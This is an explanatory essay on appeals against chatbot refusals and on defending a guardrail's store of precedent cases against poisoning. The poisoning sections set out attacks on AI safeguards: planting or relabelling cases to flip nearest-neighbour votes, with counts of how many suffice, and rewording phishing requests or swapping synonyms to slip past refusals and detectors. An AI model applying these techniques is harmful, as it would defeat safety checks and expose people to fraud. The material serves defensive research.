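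The EU's AI Act also contains a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not include a right to have the decision changed. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes that other law to include the GDPR.

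The chapter containing Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, amended *Article 113* of the Act so that the rules classifying Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 depends on that classification, so it is unclear how anyone could rely on it before then.

### Whether these laws apply to a chatbot's refusal

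An ordinary refusal, like the trainer's, probably falls under none of them.

| Provision | What it applies to | Ordinary chatbot refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Restrictions by hosting services | Doubtful |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Decisions by online platforms | No, if the chat is private |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Rarely |
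| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III | Hardly ever |

A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. A chatbot that saves conversations arguably does this. But a refusal withholds an email that the chatbot would otherwise have written, without removing or hiding anything the trainer provided. A lawyer could argue that the refusal partially suspends the service, though the trainer can still use the chatbot for everything else.

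A service counts as an online platform only if it also spreads users' content to the public, which a private chat doesn't do. If the trainer published a custom chatbot in a public gallery and the company took it down, Articles 17, 20 and 21 would be much more likely to apply.

A user who contests a refusal under the GDPR may struggle to show that its effect was serious enough. Failing to get a sample email is an inconvenience, and the trainer can write one by hand. Losing an account that the trainer needs for work is more serious, especially if software closed it without human review. Operators should therefore expect stronger legal claims over suspensions than over refusals. Even without a right to appeal, a user may be able to obtain the log entry about the refusal, because Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to the data a company holds about them.

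For most refusals, then, users depend on whatever appeal process the operator chooses to offer.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The closest working example of precedent in moderation is the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It began work in 2020. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted the company's own appeals. The Board chooses which cases to hear, looking for those with the greatest potential to guide future decisions.

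Under the charter, the Board's earlier decisions have "precedential value" and are "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. This gives them more force than an advisory precedent but less than a binding one. The clause applies only to the Board's own later cases and does not require Meta's moderators to follow the Board's reasoning on similar posts.

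An Oversight Board ruling binds Meta only on the post in question. In *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021), Facebook promised to act on that post within seven days. The board's charter requires the company only to analyse whether applying the ruling to "identical content with parallel context" is technically and operationally feasible. Meta's *Oversight Board cases* keeps the same condition.

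A precedent store could extend a ruling to many more posts, because a search can find reworded versions as well as copies, but matching the context is harder. Two people may post the same extremist photo, one to praise it and the other to condemn it, and their embeddings could be identical if the system embeds only the image. The operator would have to record the context that mattered to the ruling and check for it in each new case.

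A small panel of the Board decides each case, but every member receives the draft decision, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The Board publishes the decision with its reasoning in plain language and may include the views of members who disagreed. An operator could use a similar process for the few precedents that affect the most requests.

The usual criticism of the Board is that it reaches so few people. Users had submitted over a million cases by the time Tech Policy Press published *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, far more than the Board could hear. Its recommendations for changing the rules for everyone else are not binding, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* notes. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), though a response can be a refusal.

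The Board was also slow to take up account bans, which can hurt users more than the loss of a post. It accepted its first such case in the second half of 2025. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the Board had "due process concerns" about how Meta handles bans. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026) announced another case on 2 December, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name.

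SMEX (2026), a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, objected to how the Board announced the first account case. The announcement didn't include the content of the posts that led to the ban, so outsiders couldn't judge whether Meta had followed its own rules. A user who receives only a vague description of a precedent has the same problem.

### How often appeals succeed

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the outside bodies that Article 21 provides for. It covers six social media platforms and checks whether a decision followed the platform's own policies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of which the Centre could accept. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

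| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up content | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The figures show that many people who persist with a dispute are right. But 59% isn't the error rate for all platform decisions, because people choose which ones to dispute and are more likely to bother when they have a good argument.

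In 7,378 cases, or 72% of all decisions, the Appeals Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform didn't supply the content. Such a ruling does little for the user, since platforms don't have to follow it and nobody has examined the original decision. In some account cases, platforms reported that they couldn't find the content. A precedent system has an advantage here if it keeps complete case records and logs, because the reviewer will at least have material to examine.

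Decisions took 65 days on average. The trainer's course would be over by then, so an appeal against a chatbot's refusal has to be decided much faster to be useful.

### Private messages in the precedent store

The bank case is someone else's message, and showing it to the trainer could reveal who wrote it, since it may contain names, account details or a description of the writer's job. The operator can give the trainer a summary instead, such as "a request for a ready-to-send email aimed at a real bank's customers". The summary has to include the features that decided the case, or the trainer will be in the same position as SMEX.

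If the trainer doubts the summary, an independent reviewer can compare it with the original. The Court of Justice chose a similar solution in the Austrian case. When an explanation would involve trade secrets or other people's protected data, the company has to give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The person who wrote a stored message may have a right under the GDPR to have it deleted, and a leak could expose thousands of private conversations. The operator could replace the message with an invented one that has the same deciding features, and have a reviewer confirm that the outcome would be the same. This protects the original user better than removing names, since people can often recognise someone from their situation. But the invented message may be less like what real users type, so the operator should check that searches still find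 it. Deleting the original also prevents the operator from replaying old decisions exactly.

### Explanations that help attackers

Users can learn from an honest explanation what to change in a request, but so can attackers. A fraudster who learns, as the trainer does, that a real target counts against a request can ask for an email from an invented bank and fill in the real name later. Attackers can discover some of this anyway by trying different wordings, but a list of reasons saves them time.

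How much the operator discloses should depend on the harm. In phishing cases, the operator can name the deciding features because anyone can find examples online. It should still withhold similarity scores, which would let an attacker measure how close each rewording comes to being allowed. For requests about biological weapons, even naming the deciding feature may reveal too much. The user might then get only the name of the policy, while a reviewer with the necessary clearance examines the full record.

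### Reviewing appeals at scale

The number of appeals depends mostly on how often the guardrail refuses. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, users appeal 2% of refusals, and each appeal takes a reviewer ten minutes (all invented figures). If the guardrail refuses 0.05% of requests, as Anthropic's did in its trial, reviewers get 100 appeals a day, which take about 17 hours. If it refuses 5%, they get 10,000 appeals a day, which take almost 1,700 hours and require more than 200 full-time reviewers.

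Precedents can reduce the work of reviewing appeals, because one ruling on a bad precedent can settle every appeal that depends on it. The operator could group appeals by the precedent that changed the outcome and review the largest groups first.

A language model could also give each appeal a quick first review. But an appeal argues that the system should allow a blocked request, which means it can act as a persuasion attack on the model. So the model should check only specific points, such as whether the policy has changed or whether the request names a real bank. It should send claims it can't verify to a person.

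### Legitimacy in hard cases

Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that accuracy, the usual measure of moderation systems, is the wrong way to judge them in hard cases, where reasonable people disagree about the right answer. A case can be hard because the context is unclear, the rule is vague, several rules conflict, or following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose. For example, "William is such a Cheesehead" may be an affectionate remark about an American football fan, but a Dutch reader might take it as a wartime insult. Even at the US Supreme Court, 26 of the 43 free-speech cases Huang counted over 20 years had dissenting opinions.

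In Huang's view, easy cases call for accuracy, speed and transparency, while hard cases need legitimacy, meaning that the people affected have grounds to accept the decision even if they dislike the result. Platforms can earn legitimacy by giving good reasons and letting users take part, for example by commenting, adding information or appealing. Language models would be most useful for sorting hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, giving reviewers context and talking with users.

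The phishing request is a hard case by this definition because the relevant facts are missing. A chance to explain the purpose would help the trainer more than a slightly more accurate guardrail would, and citing a precedent invites that explanation.

One reply is that many disputes are easy to decide. In one of the Appeals Centre's examples, a Czech photographer had blurred a nude picture as Meta's rules required, but Meta removed it anyway, so the photographer needed someone to apply the rule correctly. Dave Willner, who led trust and safety at OpenAI, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* that people may agree on values fairly easily and still find it much harder to classify content according to them.

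A persuasive explanation can also lead a user to accept a bad decision. Huang cites evidence that language models write good explanations once people have told them the outcome. Such an explanation might have nothing to do with the refusal and still persuade the trainer to drop a valid appeal. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that language models moderate through vast networks of tiny rules that escape ordinary oversight. If so, a fluent explanation may describe none of the rules that produced the decision. A reviewer can at least test a cited precedent by removing it and checking whether the decision changes.

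Appeals also exclude some of the people a safety decision affects. The trainer can take part, but the bank customers who might receive a phishing email can't. A process that satisfies every user who appeals could still be unfair to the people the guardrail is meant to protect.

Huang doesn't dismiss accuracy, and also wants errors spread fairly between groups. The disagreement is mainly about how many cases are hard, and an operator has an incentive to describe its mistakes as hard cases. Independent reviewers could check this by deciding a sample of the supposedly hard cases without seeing the guardrail's answers. If nearly all of them choose the same outcome for a case, it was probably easy, and the operator should count it as an error if the guardrail chose differently.

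## Poisoning the precedent store

Poisoning means planting or altering stored cases to change later decisions. Appeals can correct wrong precedents, but a dishonest appeal can also create one. A planted case can affect every similar request, from any user, until someone removes it, whereas a jailbreak has to work each time someone uses it.

### Who could tamper with a store

An attacker may want harmful requests allowed or harmless requests blocked. Someone who wants phishing emails might plant requests like the bank case, labeled "allowed". An attacker might also plant harmless requests labeled "blocked" to damage the operator or stop a group of users from getting help. The operator will probably notice false refusals sooner than wrongly allowed requests, because wrongly blocked users complain.

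What an attacker can do also depends on the way in.

| Way in | What the attacker needs | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and appeals | A user account | The person or model that decides whether a report is right |
| Contributed datasets | A dataset that the operator imports | The operator's checks on imported labels |
| Automatic learning from traffic | The ability to send requests | The model that judges each exchange and writes the case |
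| Direct write access | A staff login, a stolen key or a badly configured database | Access controls |

Imported data is an easily overlooked way to poison the store. For example, GuardrailAgent relies on popular public datasets, so an attacker could publish a useful dataset that contains a few false labels.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) compared three attacks on the memories of AI agents, using a memory of 1,000 entries. Planted entries surfaced for every test request when the attacker could write to the memory and influence later requests. With less access, they surfaced for 14% or 7% of requests. Even at 14%, an entry that stays in place has a more than 90% chance of surfacing at least once in 16 independent requests.

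### How many planted cases change a vote

Suppose the five cases nearest to a request vote on whether to block it, and four are labelled "blocked" and one "allowed". An attacker plants an "allowed" case close enough to the request to enter the top five. This adds an "allowed" vote and pushes out the most distant of the original five cases. If that case was labelled "blocked", the lead for blocking shrinks from three votes to one.

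After n such cases, the lead is a − b − 2n. The outcome changes once this falls below zero, so the smallest number that works is

n = ⌊(a − b)/2⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 4 against 1, n is 2. The vote goes from 4–1 to 3–2 and then to 2–3. Even a unanimous vote gives way to three planted cases when k is 5, and to seven when k is 13.

The attacker needs to plant three cases if the most distant neighbour is the one "allowed" case, because the first planted case only replaces that neighbour. Relabelling a stored "blocked" case always shifts the lead by two.

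The formula assumes that a tie leaves the decision unchanged. If ties count as "block", false refusals are easier to cause than false approvals, because one planted case overturns a 3–1 vote to allow a request, while overturning a 3–1 vote to block takes two.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved the matching guarantee. A majority vote cannot change as long as the number of added, altered or removed cases is at most

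⌈(a − b + t)/2⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and t is 1 if the current winner would also win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. With t = 1, this is exactly one less than n. Researchers call such a guarantee certified, because it holds however cleverly the attacker chooses the cases.

Jia and colleagues tested their method only on image datasets, in one test with 1,000 poisoned examples. A vote can withstand that many only if the winning label leads by about 2,000 votes or more, but the guardrails described earlier consult only 1 to 16 neighbours. The guarantee also assumes a fixed request, and an attacker can reword a request until the vote is close.

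Weighting votes by similarity makes them easier to overturn. At the temperature of 0.05 used earlier, a planted case with a similarity of 0.99 has about 16 times the weight of one at 0.85, so it would outvote four "blocked" cases at 0.85. It helps to require at least four of five neighbours to agree before the system decides. One planted case can then turn a 4–1 vote to block into a referral to a person, but it takes three planted cases to get the request allowed.

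To reverse a wrong 4–1 decision, an operator needs at least two new cases, just as an attacker would. A larger k makes the store harder to poison, but it makes honest corrections harder by the same amount. This trade-off holds as long as every case counts the same, so an operator who wants both fast updates and resistance to tampering has to trust some sources more than others.

### A poisoning test on safety decisions

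In the most relevant experiment, Choi and colleagues tested MEMBRANE, the guardrail whose stored cells pair a condition for blocking with one for allowing. They built a clean memory from 80 pairs of requests, then added poisoned cells at rates of 10% and 20%. One simulated attacker controlled the feedback MEMBRANE learned from but couldn't see inside the system. Another knew the cell format and wrote poisoned cells directly into the store.

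The table shows the false refusal rate (FRR) for attacks meant to block harmless requests and the attack success rate (ASR) for attacks meant to get harmful requests allowed.

| Attacker | Poison rate | FRR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Controls feedback | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Controls feedback | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Writes to the store | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% |
| Writes to the store | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% |
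| Writes to the store, unvetted cells down-weighted | 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Writes to the store, unvetted cells down-weighted | 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% |

Direct write access tripled the false refusals, but no attack raised the attack success rate above 2.5%. The percentages fit a sample of 240 decisions, in which case the rise from 2.1% to 2.5% amounts to a single decision. Attacks meant to make the guardrail allow harmful requests sometimes made it stricter instead. When the attacker controlled the feedback, the false refusal rate in that part of the test rose from 5.0% to 9.2%.

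Choi and colleagues attribute this to the model using retrieved cells as context without being bound by them. Class-RAG was similarly lopsided and was far more likely to follow false labels when they favoured blocking. Poisoning guardrails of this kind seems to threaten ordinary users' access more than it threatens safety. A plain vote has no such protection because it follows the majority even when those labels are false.

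The low ASR may partly reflect an easy test. Without poison, it was 2.1%, compared with an average of 9.1% over the seven settings in Choi and colleagues' component tests, so the harmful requests were probably easier than usual to recognise. False cells might have more influence when the model is in doubt. An average can also hide a targeted attack, because someone who wants one kind of phishing email needs the guardrail to fail only on requests for that kind.

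Choi and colleagues did not model an attacker who also knows the guard's prompt. The prompt tells the model to respect the cells' conditions for allowing a request, so such an attacker could target those conditions. Operators should therefore keep the prompt secret, but not rely on its secrecy.

### Trusting some sources more than others

Provenance is the record of who added a case, how, and who checked it. In the last two rows of the table, MEMBRANE multiplied the similarity of every unvetted cell by 0.1 before ranking, and it no longer retrieved any poisoned cells.

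Down-weighting effectively excludes unvetted cells. MEMBRANE's similarity score is 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for a cell whose embedding is at right angles to the request's. An unvetted cell that matches the request perfectly scores 0.1 after down-weighting, so vetted cells on unrelated topics outrank it. Any weight below 0.5 would have the same effect. This protects the store from unvetted cells, but a patch for a new jailbreak does nothing until someone has vetted it.

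Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured this cost in an open-source memory system for AI agents. The system ranks entries mainly by

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for material from untrusted channels, such as web pages. An untrusted entry outranks a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7wₜ/wₛ. At the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, that is 0.175. The planted entries were worded like the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect.

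Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. The table shows the share of 120 questions that the system answered correctly. In the middle column, 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the memory. In the last column, there was no attack, but the entries containing the answers came through an untrusted channel.

| Weight on trust | With false entries planted | With true but untrusted evidence |
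|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 85.8% |
| 0.15 (default) | 31.7% | – |
| 0.35 | 47.5% | 4.2% |

Without poison, accuracy was 85.0%. The higher weight recovered some of the accuracy lost to the attack, but it also excluded all true but untrusted evidence from the results. In a precedent store, such evidence would include an unknown user's accurate report of a new jailbreak.

Lowering the weight of votes after retrieval has a different flaw, because a planted case still takes a reviewed case's place. If unreviewed cases count for a tenth of a vote, three planted cases could replace three of the blocking cases in the 4–1 example, leaving 1 vote for blocking and 1.3 for allowing, so the attacker needs only one more case than before.

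Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material can come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested the idea. In theory, it would work well when the k retrieved neighbours vote on the decision. If at most c of them can be unreviewed, planted cases can't overturn a lead of more than 2c, however many are in the store. With k = 5 and c = 1, they could change a 3–2 vote but not a 4–1 or 5–0 vote. An unreviewed patch could still settle close cases immediately, but reversing a clear line of precedents would need a reviewer.

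These methods work only if the provenance is accurate. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) has a server sign each new entry with a secret key and ignores entries without a valid signature. This cut the success rate of unsigned attacks from 93–100% to zero. Signing doesn't stop false reports that users submit through the normal route, because the server signs those too.

Copies of an untrusted report can also end up marked as trusted. Suppose a user submits a false report of a jailbreak, and the operator's model writes 50 variants of it. If the source field names only the model, all 50 variants enter the store as trusted cases. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory that keeps a signed trust label for each new entry and a record of the entries it came from. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) uses the lower of two trust scores, one for the source and one for the content, because a planted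 entry could earn a high content score through confident wording alone. Generated variants should likewise never get a higher trust rating than the report they are based on.

### Checking cases before they take effect

A precedent store that updates automatically from feedback lets the parties to a case create precedents themselves. In court, they can argue for a precedent, but only a judge can create one. Requiring review before a case is published to the store gives reviewers the judge's role.

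*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes software that keeps a proposed entry out of searches until a reviewer has compared it with the current contents and approved it. The software logs each decision. An optional feature approves entries automatically once a reviewer has consistently accepted similar ones. An operator should leave this feature off for a precedent store, since an attacker could submit good cases first so that similar bad ones are approved automatically.

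Review can be quick. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, staff confirm each new threat before the system generates training data for it, and they take over if the automatic process fails. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. These figures are for retraining a guardrail, so they are only a rough guide to how long it takes to review precedents.

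Automatic screening of the text is much weaker. Karunanidhi's system checked every entry for hidden instructions, leaked passwords and similar warning signs. It caught 83.2% of the hidden instructions in a standard test but rejected none of the 360 false entries, which were ordinary sentences containing a wrong fact. Sharma proves that, if fluent text exists close to any point in the embedding space, no fixed filter based on content alone can guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it.

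Poisoning is easier to detect in a precedent store than in a store of facts, because a model can compare a case's label with the operator's written policy, while a filter needs outside knowledge to recognise a false fact. If the store records each case's factors, an ordinary program can also look for contradictions, such as an "allowed" case with the same factors as the bank case. An attacker could avoid the contradiction by adding a factor that favours allowing, such as a claimed training purpose, so these checks work best on crude attacks.

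Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, flags entries that are unusually similar to users' queries. It averages an entry's highest and mean similarity to recent queries, and rejects the entry if the result exceeds the average for known good entries by more than two standard deviations. With ordinary settings, it caught 40%, 20% and 0% of the entries planted by three kinds of attack. When Gowda calibrated it with the wording used in the third attack, it caught all of that attack's entries. Swapping in a few synonyms let 80% to 100% of planted entries through without making them harder to retrieve.

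The idea also fits a precedent store badly, because a useful precedent is supposed to resemble future requests, and many precedents are real requests. A precedent added to block a popular jailbreak would look especially suspicious.

Waiting for more evidence is a better fit. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, built a guardrail memory at Google from users' reports of wrong decisions. It turns reports into broad rules, adds narrower ones where similar cases have different labels, and applies a broad rule only when its confidence is high enough. Confidence is a low quantile of the distribution

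Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

where s counts the reports that support the rule and c those that contradict it. With a 5% quantile, chosen here as an illustration, one supporting report gives a confidence of 0.22 and ten give 0.76.

Kim and colleagues reversed a share of the reported labels at random and measured average F1 on three sets of safety and privacy decisions.

| Memory | No false labels | 10% false | 20% false |
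|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Stored cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

False labels did little harm when the system used stored cases, because each one affects only requests similar to the mislabelled case. A rule drawn from a false report can affect many more. This is a good argument for precedents, but random errors do much less harm than errors an attacker chooses. An attacker would concentrate the false labels on one kind of request and could send ten supporting reports from ten accounts. The system should therefore count independent sources, such as verified organisations, and not just reports.

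### Filtering the retrieved cases

A system can also look for planted cases after retrieval. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, start from the observation that planted texts supporting the same false answer tend to lie close together. Their filter works in four steps:

1. It retrieves ten texts instead of five and removes near-duplicates.
2. It groups the remaining texts by similarity.
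3. It scores each group of three or more by multiplying its relevance to the question, the logarithm of its size plus one, and its compactness.
4. It removes the group with the highest score.

With five planted texts per question, GuardRAG cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 30% to 8% on one set of factual questions and from 40% to zero on another. In a separate test with the older Llama-2-13B, an attacker who could use feedback from the filter still succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defence.

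Honest texts can be close together too. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, accuracy fell from 90% to 72% even without an attack. A patched precedent store would have this problem constantly, because the generated variants of a jailbreak form a tight, relevant group with a single label. GuardRAG could remove the patch just when a matching attack arrived. It also never removes a group of fewer than three, and two planted cases are enough to overturn a 4–1 vote.

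*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) removes each retrieved text in turn and checks how the answer changes. It discards the text whose removal changes the answer most or makes the model more certain. No attack succeeded in tests with this defence, but the attacks succeeded on only 2.9% to 10.1% of questions without it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss several planted texts that agree, because removing one leaves the others in place.

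A more basic problem for a guardrail is that the removal test can flag a good precedent. Auditors use the same test to find the precedent that decided a case. The bank case may change the outcome because it is the best precedent in the store, and a filter like RAGuard would still discard it. It would be safer to use the test as a warning and send the request to a person if the decision depends on one unreviewed case.

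### Deciding several times and taking a majority

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved texts into separate groups, has a model answer from each group, and combines the answers. A few planted texts can then affect only a few answers. In Jiao and colleagues' tests with Llama-2-13B, RobustRAG lowered the attack success rate on one question set from 74% to 33% with three planted texts, but only from 77% to 62% with five.

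A guardrail could make a separate decision from each precedent and take a vote. An attacker would then again have to poison as many precedents as it takes to flip a kNN vote. But the model could not compare cases, because it would be given the bank case without the training case. Models given examples with only one label also tend to repeat that label.

Sharma's second defence keeps the cases together. It retrieves 20 signed entries, draws five at random, has the model answer, and repeats this until it has five answers to vote on. If t of the m retrieved entries are planted, a sample of k contains at least one of them with probability

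q = 1 − C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. With one planted entry among 20, q is 25%. The attacker needs at least three bad samples out of five, which has a probability of 10.4%. The measured ASR was 8.0%, compared with 93% to 100% without the defence.

The guarantee weakens quickly as planted entries are added. By the same formula, the limit rises to 40% with two and 68% with three. The system handled 90% of ordinary questions well with signatures alone and 85% with both defences. Tests of newer methods are also mild. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also combines answers from random subsets, but its default setting of 20% poison among eight texts rounds down to one planted text.

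Most of these defences come from work on question answering or general agent memory. Only Choi and colleagues tested theirs on safety decisions against deliberate poisoning.

| Defence | Tested on | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Down-weighting unvetted cells (Choi and colleagues) | Safety decisions, deliberate poisoning | Vetting each cell |
| Waiting for evidence (Kim and colleagues) | Safety and privacy decisions, random errors | Periodic updates outside live traffic |
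| Trust in the ranking score (Karunanidhi) | Questions about past conversations | A little arithmetic |
| Anomaly detection (Gowda) | Agent memory | About 2 ms per new entry |
| Removing suspicious groups (Jiao and colleagues) | Factual questions | Twice as many retrieved texts, no extra model calls |
| Removing texts in turn (Kumar and colleagues) | Factual questions | Six model runs for five texts |
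| Random samples and a majority (Sharma) | Questions about company information | Five answers, each judged by a model |

The results may not carry over to guardrail models. A model answering a factual question often has to rely on the retrieved text, while a guardrail model also has its safety training, which may protect it from false permissions. But a guardrail has only two possible outcomes, so an attacker doesn't need to make it produce a particular false statement.

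### Undoing the damage

Some planted cases will get past any of these checks, so the operator also needs a way to remove them. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that most poisoned responses returned to the clean answer when the researchers removed the planted entry from the retrieved set. The effect of a false label is harder to undo in a fine-tuned guardrail, because it is spread through the model's weights.

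Finding the planted cases is harder than deleting them. Munirathinam reports that a record of each entry's source helped most in recovering a poisoned store. Without a source field, the operator can't withdraw just the bad batch, and may have to restore an old copy of the store and lose every legitimate patch made since. A merged rule drawn from one planted case and nine sound ones also has to be rewritten.

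Rerunning the affected decisions, as is done after a successful appeal, will identify the users who were wrongly refused. But nobody can take back a phishing email the chatbot has already written, so rollback is a better remedy for false refusals than for harmful answers.

### What a public store gives attackers

Publishing the store would make decisions easier to audit, but it would also help attackers, even those who can't add a case. Anyone with a copy and the same embedding model could calculate the vote on any wording without sending a suspicious request. They could look for harmful requests that the vote already allows, topics with no close precedent, and decisions that one planted case would overturn.

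Publishing only the embeddings could still expose working jailbreaks and private messages. Sharma notes that attackers can sometimes recover the original text from embeddings.

Choi and colleagues released the attack data used to build MEMBRANE's memory, because outsiders can't reproduce or audit a defence whose data is secret. Their examples were variations on prompts that were already public. A live store, however, may contain attacks that few people know about and that still work on other companies' models.

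An operator could instead give auditors the full store in confidence and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single case. MemLineage keeps an auditable record of this kind. Auditors could use the fingerprint to confirm that the store they are inspecting is the one the operator committed to on a given date. This would reveal later tampering, but not cases that were already poisoned by that date.
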